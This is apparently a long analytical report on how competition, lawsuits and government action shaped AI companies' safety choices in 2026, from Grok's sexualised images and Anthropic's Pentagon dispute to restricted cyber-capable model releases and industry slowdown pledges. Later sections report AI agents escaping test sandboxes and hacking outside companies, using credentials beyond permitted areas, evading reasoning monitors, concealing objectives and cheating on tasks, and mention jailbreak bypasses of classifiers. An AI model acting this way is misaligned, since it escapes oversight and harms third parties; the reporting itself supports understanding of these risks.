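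The lawsuits are about who is responsible for what a user asks an AI model to make. In July xAI sued a user in South Carolina, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse images. The company was also facing lawsuits claiming that xAI was responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). That month Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026).

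On November 23 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). They argue that Musk's companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed Grok (AsiaOne, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*). The liability for making a permissive product, L in the two-company example, will be much higher if the courts accept this argument, but will stay low if they hold only the users responsible.

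In January, US lawmakers asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps remained available. The two companies had considerable power over xAI's standards, because they could have removed the apps within a day, and a phone app that loses both stores loses most of its new users.

### What SpaceX told its investors

SpaceX filed its prospectus on May 20, before its initial public offering, and amended it on June 1. In the amended version, the *S-1/A*, the company says that the Spicy and Unhinged modes are meant to give users "greater flexibility and control" but carry "heightened risks", including exploitative images of people who haven't consented. It warns that new laws might force it to restrict or drop its "less constrained modes", and that regulators might shut it out of some markets, which it acknowledges "has occurred in the past".

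SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, according to WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Only some of this sum relates to complaints about the Grok images, so the total isn't what the images cost the company. The image feature was also just three days old at the end of December. A company can adjust its year-end accounts for what it learns afterwards, but most of the images didn't exist when the year ended.

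Such a reserve can cover more than the Grok deepfakes. The litigation that SpaceX described in August also included privacy claims in California, patent disputes in Texas and elsewhere, and conflicts over content moderation in Europe and the United States, according to *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026). By then the reserve had fallen to $354 million (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026), perhaps because SpaceX had paid some claims or lowered its estimates. The reserve includes only losses that the company considers probable and can reasonably estimate, so a large fine that is still uncertain wouldn't appear in it.

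### Whether permissiveness paid, and whether rivals followed

Permissiveness very likely brought Grok users. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) reports about 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features at the end of March. Vergnolle cites an outside estimate of 83.5 million for the last quarter of 2025. That would be a 40% increase, but the two figures come from different sources and may count different things. Recent xAI employees had estimated that sexual uses made up well over half of Grok's traffic. The surge in images at the New Year also suggests that many people wanted the tool.

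Revenue was much less impressive. The unit that contains X and xAI took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone once earned in a quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). SpaceX admits in its prospectus that it has a "limited number of customers" for its AI products compared with some competitors. Ars Technica's *As Grok flounders, SpaceX bets future on beating Big Tech at AI* (2026) says customers generally favour models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A feature that draws casual users and alarms advertisers is a poor way to make money from either group, though Grok's abilities and price also affect whether businesses choose it.

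No major rival copied the feature. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all declined the prompts that Reuters tried. But WIRED had reported in December 2025 that users could get Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis, although both companies had rules against it. The companies differed in what they meant to allow and in how hard they worked to enforce their rules.

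OpenAI, by contrast, shelved its adult mode in March, soon after Grok's troubles showed how much such a product could damage a company's reputation. But OpenAI had other reasons for the decision and didn't cite Grok. The evidence is therefore good that rivals held back, but only suggestive that Grok's troubles made them stricter.

Vergnolle asks how low the industry will set its moral standards to win. In this case, only one large company lowered them this far. The harm was visible, most of the public found it disgusting, and companies that sell to schools, advertisers and banks had more to lose than to gain by doing the same.

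### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was already a military supplier when its dispute with the Defense Department began. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that it signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Most of the following dates also come from that summary.

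| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth meets Dario Amodei and demands that Anthropic accept such a term by February 27 |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and OpenAI announces its own agreement |
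| March 3 | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude "presents a significant supply chain risk" |
| March 6 | The department orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

A supply-chain-risk designation is meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems, for instance because a foreign power might sabotage them. Because of the designation, Anthropic lost its own contract, and defence contractors are also barred from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

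The department argued that the elected government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Its lawyers also told a court that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought the military was crossing the company's limits. Amodei answered that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also said surveillance law hasn't kept up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from records the government can buy without a warrant.

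The department said it had no plans for either use, so the dispute was mostly about who decides. The department's argument is a good reason to buy from another company, since no army wants a supplier that may object during an operation. It is a much weaker reason for a label that also restricts what other companies may buy from Anthropic.

### The agreement OpenAI signed

OpenAI agreed that the department could use its models for all lawful purposes, the phrase Anthropic had refused. It also published three limits, two of them much like Anthropic's. The department wouldn't use the models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions about people. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safeguards on them, and involve employees with security clearances.

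Critics pointed out that the contract tied these limits to existing law and policy. On weapons, for example, it ruled out autonomous use where law or department policy required human control. Anthropic had wanted prohibitions that applied even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI replied that the contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes couldn't weaken it. But that doesn't close gaps already in the law, and Amodei's main concern about surveillance was one of those gaps.

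In response to the criticism, Altman admitted in the first days of March that the hurried announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI then added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from commercial sources. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The new terms were stricter than those OpenAI had first accepted, and closer to Anthropic's. This is a modest case of a rival copying a stricter practice, although it happened only after OpenAI had won the contract.

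### How customers responded

Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store on February 28, the day after OpenAI's announcement. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated that US downloads of Claude rose by 37% on February 27 and by another 51% the next day. People uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the rate of the day before.

The refusal wasn't the only cause of Claude's rise. The app was just outside the top 100 at the end of January and, helped by a Super Bowl advertisement, spent most of February in the top 20. A download chart also measures how fast people install an app, not how many use or pay for it. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, so even a large jump in removals meant losing only a small share of them. Still, the jump came within a day of the two companies' decisions, and it is some of the best evidence that ordinary customers will notice a refusal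 and reward it.

Some of the reaction came from people AI companies compete to hire. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the agreement. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, and so did Microsoft, which sells Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. The staff reaction fits Amodei's claim that employees can push companies towards caution, though one senior resignation is a small loss for a company of OpenAI's size.

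The lost $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, whose revenue in February was running at about $14 billion a year. Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole sum in one year, it would have been less than 2% of revenue. The designation threatened much more revenue. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, because other customers might also leave. Anthropic was asking the court for help, so it had an interest in making the damage sound large.

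### Two courts and two labels

The department based the designation on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. A judge in one court struck down the designation and the other court upheld it, so reports of either outcome are correct.

On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the department's view that using Claude presented a risk the law covers, and the third dissented.

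Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said the department had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

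The court hadn't decided on this request by November 20, and the designation that the appeals court upheld still stands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but they show that the full court may overturn a panel's ruling.

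### When a refusal only changes the supplier

A refusal may prevent a harmful use or merely send the customer elsewhere. Suppose that a share *s* of the customers a company turns away find another supplier, and that each of them then does *q* times as much harm as before. The refusal prevents a fraction

1 − *sq*

of the harm. If a tenth of the customers go elsewhere and do the same damage there, the refusal prevents 90% of it. If all of them go elsewhere and do the same damage, it prevents nothing. And if all of them find a more careless supplier, with *q* = 1.2, the refusal makes the harm 20% worse.

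For Grok's images, *s* was probably low. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, yet The New York Times reports that Grok's output in a few days surpassed the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. Most of the people using Grok this way apparently hadn't been using those apps. They made the pictures because Grok was free, already on their screen and needed only a one-sentence request. If xAI had refused these requests from the start, many of these people would not have made the pictures elsewhere.

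For a determined abuser who goes looking for a service that will make these images, *s* is close to 1. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, found that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok and quotes a post that asks readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. Strict rules at a mass-market company therefore prevent a great deal of casual harm but do little to stop the people most intent on causing it.

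The Pentagon was a single, determined customer with a large budget, so *s* was close to 1 from the start. xAI had agreed to the "all lawful" standard for classified work days before Anthropic refused, and OpenAI signed within hours of the refusal. The refusal's effect on people who might come under surveillance depends almost entirely on *q*. If OpenAI's amended terms are as strict in practice as Anthropic's prohibitions, *q* is about the same as it would have been with Anthropic's limits in place. If the department had turned to a supplier with no limits, *q* would have been higher.

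The department had rejected Anthropic's prohibitions, so Anthropic could either accept the new term or lose the customer, and those are the two options to compare. Accepting might have kept some influence, for example through safeguards in the model itself, which is roughly the choice OpenAI made. But it would also have shown every other supplier that a company gives up its limits when the government threatens it.

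Refusals can still matter when another supplier is ready. Claude was the first frontier model on the department's classified networks, and replacing it took time, as the 180-day deadline shows. The public also learned from the dispute what the government was asking for, and public criticism then improved OpenAI's contract. OpenAI might never have added its surveillance clause if Anthropic had quietly signed. A company may also refuse simply because it doesn't want to take part in something it thinks is wrong, and that reason still applies when other suppliers are willing.

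No company can lower *s* alone, but several can by refusing together. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all kept the same prohibitions, the department would have had to accept them, use weaker models or build its own. But each company would have been tempted to drop the prohibitions to win the contract, as in the prisoner's dilemma. An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer might also break antitrust law.

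### Who imposed the penalties

| Who acted | Against whom | How long it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | OpenAI | One day | Lost users, and stricter contract terms within days |
| The US government as buyer | Anthropic | Seven days from the demand to the formal designation | Loss of Pentagon business, including through contractors |
| Governments that blocked Grok | xAI | About two weeks | Temporary loss of markets |
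| European Commission | X | More than ten months | Investigation still open in December |
| US states | SpaceX | Almost eleven months | Lawsuits filed in November |

Anthropic was penalized for being strict within a week, while the heaviest possible penalties for Grok's permissiveness may still be years away. Companies care less about penalties that are distant and uncertain. Suppose a company expects a product to carry a 30% chance of a $1 billion fine in three years, and values money a sixth less for each year of delay. It would then treat the fine as costing about $174 million today. If the product brings in more than that before the fine arrives, a company that cares only about profit will release it.

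Other companies could draw a fairly clear lesson from the Pentagon's actions, which is that a military supplier that insists on its own limits may lose much more than the contract. Anthropic warned the appeals court that the ruling leaves US companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. It is now safer for a supplier to accept "all lawful uses" and put its limits into technical safeguards, as OpenAI did. Those safeguards may work well, but outsiders can't read them in a contract or tell when a company loosens them.

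Customers taught the opposite lesson, though a weaker one. They rewarded Anthropic and embarrassed OpenAI because both companies' decisions made headlines on the same weekend and were easy to understand. They can't react that way to a shortened safety test they never hear about. Grok's pictures were just as visible, and other companies could easily see that the extra traffic wasn't worth the trouble.

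## Releasing models judged dangerous, April to November 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model that it considered too dangerous to sell to everyone. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were both selling models with similar abilities, offering the public a heavily guarded version and vetted customers a less restricted one. The companies' safety frameworks played little part in these decisions.

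### Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these abilities as the main reason for not releasing the model to the public. Instead, on April 7, Anthropic offered it to organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the restriction was meant to give the software industry time to prepare.

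Anthropic stated that its framework hadn't required it to hold back Mythos Preview. Its promise to delay when it had a clear lead covered only models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of that, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It therefore held back more than it had promised, six weeks after weakening the promise. This complicates the case against the February revision, although the framework also left Anthropic free to release the model.

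Holding the model back from the public may have cost Anthropic less than it seems. It charged partners $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the price of the later public version. Anthropic was also short of computing power in June, when it planned to drop its new public model from subscriptions after two weeks unless it had enough capacity. If it was equally short in April, it could hardly have served everyone.

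### A head start of four weeks

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had made by training an existing model to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also describes the expansion of a vetting programme, begun in February, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Only the most thoroughly vetted users could get the new model. OpenAI argued that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

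The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* calls OpenAI's approach the opposite bet to Anthropic's, with a weaker model offered to a much wider audience. Restricting a model to large firms leaves small software companies without direct help from it, but admitting thousands of members to a programme gives an attacker a better chance of slipping in.

Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. By May 5 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had beaten Mythos Preview on a range of hacking exercises, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Defenders had about four weeks before a second company had these skills, instead of the six months or more they had hoped for. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version, so ordinary attackers couldn't freely use them.

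Google was among the first companies with access to Mythos Preview, so it benefited from a competitor's restraint. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that other organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic initially gave access to about 40 organizations and had expanded it to more than 200 companies and governments by early June.

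### Fable 5 and its wide safety margin

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two models share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

Fable's most important safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate would be much higher for a biologist, because Opus handled most requests about biology and chemistry. A test that counts refusals would miss this restriction, because the user still gets an answer.

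The classifiers also screen for distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic says it is concerned that somebody could release a copy without safeguards. This may well be true, but screening for distillation also protects Anthropic's business.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A user who finds a small gap in the classifiers will usually reach only harmless material, because they start blocking well before requests become dangerous. More than 1,000 hours of outside testing found no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. However, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, made some progress towards one in a brief test.

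Anthropic said it blocked so much biology because it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". A company can therefore shorten the delay without making things easier for attackers, if it accepts crude safeguards that also hinder legitimate users. The two-company example leaves out this option.

### The Commerce Department's order

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government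 didn't publish the letter, so most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud service. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, nobody could release a new one. Anthropic later found that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the same demonstration.

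This argument measures marginal risk against rivals' models, a comparison Anthropic ruled out in 2023 to avoid a race to the bottom. It is more convincing here than as an excuse for releasing a dangerous model, because the dispute was about whether one bypass had exposed anything dangerous. If much weaker models can do the same thing, the bypass probably didn't expose a dangerous capability.

The government's concern was still understandable. Anthropic had said Fable was safe to sell because of its safeguards, and outsiders had got past one of them within days. But a ban on foreigners was a strange response, since American criminals can use a bypass just as well.

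The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. By Anthropic's account, the intervention therefore made the product stricter but not much safer. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and computing power to test them. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

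Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The existing tools include other companies' models, so the same jailbreak will score lower as those models improve. Williams and colleagues warned about this drifting baseline.

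### Sol and the government's customer list

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, while Fable was still off the market. At the government's request, it limited the model to a small group of partners. The Next Web (2026) describes this as the first launch of an American frontier model under a government-managed access list, with officials approving customers one at a time.

OpenAI's framework didn't require such a list. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but didn't build a complete one, so OpenAI rated it below Critical. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making government approval the long-term default because it keeps useful tools from developers and defenders. But OpenAI had good reason to agree after seeing what had happened to Fable. It put Sol on wider sale about two weeks later, while Mythos 5 was still restricted (Quartz,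 2026).

### One model, two products

Anthropic kept the same division in its later releases. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models it released on November 9 again share an underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

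Vetting helps because a request to find flaws in software can look the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in 1,000 applicants is an attacker, and that vetting rejects 99% of attackers and 10% of honest applicants. Only about one in 90,000 of the people admitted is then an attacker. However, that attacker gets a model with fewer safeguards, and a tenth of honest applicants are denied access.

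The arrangement reduces the pressure to loosen restrictions on the public version, because the security firms that most want a permissive model can buy a different product. It also gives AI companies considerable power over which security firms get the best tools.

OpenAI seems to have adopted this practice first. It started its vetting programme in February, and Anthropic was still planning a formal application scheme in June. In 2026 Anthropic was the first of the two to withhold its strongest model from the public, though OpenAI had done the same with the full GPT-2 in 2019.

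### Astra reaches "Critical"

On August 7 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model can meet this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's framework required the company to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified good enough safeguards and security controls.

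OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules and allowed other work to continue under closer monitoring. It also delayed some training, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in.

This met the requirement on some readings but not on others. The framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified its safeguards, and the company listed new controls in the August 7 announcement. But it hadn't published a detailed Critical standard that outsiders could use to check those controls. OpenAI wrote the rules itself, decided that it had satisfied them, and released the model less than four weeks after the announcement.

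OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and began selling the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary buyers could use it for defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but not for creating attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got its advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to give vetted defenders access later.

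In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker who made ten independent attempts against Astra would still have about a 59% chance of getting past these refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also filters the model's output, looks for suspicious patterns across conversations and makes the model more cautious with high-risk accounts.

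Another layer monitors the model's written reasoning for signs that it is about to do something unauthorized. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this works less well on Astra than on Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released it anyway, with monitoring on all external use of tools, and reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. The decision is defensible, but it means that one of the main safeguards is less reliable on a more dangerous model.

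### What rivals and frameworks contributed

| Decision in 2026 | What the rival had just done | What the company's framework required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview, April 7 | Nothing comparable, by Anthropic's estimate | No limit on access | Held back |
| OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber, April 14 | Limited a stronger model to a few partners | Strong safeguards against misuse | Gave wider access to a weaker model |
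| Anthropic releases Fable 5, June 9 | Released GPT-5.5 with safeguards | Filters for chemical and biological weapons | Matched the public release, with filters broader than required |
| OpenAI limits Sol, June 26 | Lost Fable to a government order | Strong safeguards against misuse | Held back at the government's request |
| OpenAI releases Astra, September 3 | Released Fable 5.1 two days earlier | A halt until it had specified Critical safeguards | Delayed some work, then released with limits |

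Only the Astra decision involved a framework rule that could seriously delay a product. OpenAI could not easily have used its competitor clause to avoid this rule, because the clause applies only if a rival lacks comparable safeguards. Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 to the public and reserving Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). One company's restraint can therefore make it harder for another to justify loosening its own rules.

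The evidence that rivals sped up these releases is weaker. Anthropic had hoped from the start to sell Mythos-level abilities to everyone once it had better safeguards, and in the month before Fable's launch it doubled the number of people working on those safeguards. GPT-5.5 probably made Anthropic more eager to finish quickly, but Anthropic didn't give this as a reason.

### How much an agent may do alone

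An agent's default permissions determine what it can do without a person's approval, such as running code or using the internet, and affect how useful it is. When OpenAI's monitors flag an action by Astra, OpenAI may ask users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex to review it. A task running through OpenAI's paid interface for developers stops instead, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

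False alarms are a bigger problem in long tasks. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000. A task with ten actions has a 0.1% chance of being interrupted, but one with 2,000 actions has an 18% chance. The customers who want the most autonomy therefore have the most to gain from looser monitoring, and their agents can also do the most damage unnoticed.

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI gave agents a larger role. On September 29, it added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and are "built to handle everything" (OpenAI, 2026).

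The summer's best-known break-ins happened during the companies' own tests. The agents in OpenAI's test lacked safeguards that its public products have, and OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. Anthropic judged this behaviour reckless but found no attempt to hide it.

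Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). These four companies have different policies on what their products may do. Their similar failures suggest that the industry was testing very capable agents without containing them well enough, regardless of how much product risk each company tolerated.

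The incidents made companies stricter. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, usually to work around a restriction, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident to build a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

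Anthropic's models improved too. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the barriers around its models. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside its permitted area in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 generated text saying that it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so it may behave worse in real use.

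### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In early December, the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which uses 25 scenarios to compare the share of runs in which different companies' agents cheat on their tasks.

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
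| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may not mean much. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so Fable's rate could come from one scenario. On the same assumption, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 13 scenarios to score above 50%.

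The results also depend on what counts as cheating and who decides. UK AISI counts an agent as cheating if, without being prompted to cheat, it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A language model reviews everything the agent did, and UK AISI treats the resulting rates as minimums because the reviewer may miss some cases.

Gray Swan's rates measure a product's quality but are poor evidence of its maker's intent. Google sells one model that cheated in 8% of runs and another that cheated in 63%, and Google is unlikely to have wanted the second to cheat eight times as often. If developers reward results that look successful without checking how the model got them, they can unintentionally train it to cheat, much as OpenAI unintentionally trained GPT-4o to flatter.

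Companies also have a commercial reason to fix this fault, since customers who pay for finished work don't want an agent that fakes it. Cheating differs in this way from a permissive content policy, which some customers want. A company may still sell a model that it knows cheats often, perhaps because the model is fast or cheap. To tell whether a company did this, one would need to know what its own tests showed before the release.

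## Attempts to slow down together, September to December 2026

By the summer of 2026 many people inside the leading AI companies wanted the whole industry to slow down. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that over 1,100 employees, including Dario Amodei, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Like the two companies in the earlier example, each of their employers might accept a slower pace if its rivals did too, but expected to lose by slowing down alone.

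### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a group of badly aligned agents would do. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

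Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

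Only the first step bound Anthropic alone, and by November the company had begun working with evaluators. This promise is fairly easy to keep compared with a delay. It takes staff time and creates some risk of leaks and embarrassing findings, but it doesn't keep a product off the market. It may still be the most useful of the three steps, because the other two depend on it. Although anyone with an account can test a finished model, only someone inside the company can see whether it has postponed a training run.

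### OpenAI's delay and the White House accord

In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. This delay is weaker evidence of caution than one without an accident would be, because a company that can't contain its model has a selfish reason to stop. Outsiders also had little way to check how much training OpenAI had postponed.

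On September 29, Sam Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which makes the postponement look less costly. Also on September 29, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

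Also on September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

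The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Signing required little of companies that already tested their models and published frameworks, but more of xAI, whose Grok safety team had been tiny. The auditors report to the company's own board, however, so the public may never learn that a signatory has failed an audit. A company can also follow the accord fully and develop AI as fast as before, because the accord doesn't attempt to slow development. *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported on the accord alongside the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

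### What Anthropic told its investors

Four weeks later, Anthropic told future shareholders in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is "required to balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against the interests of the people it affects and its official purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting benefit. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the directors, though Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Outside shareholders therefore can neither force the managers to slow down nor remove them for doing so.

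In the filing, Anthropic acknowledges the danger of moving fast. Nolan quotes its statement that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warns that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

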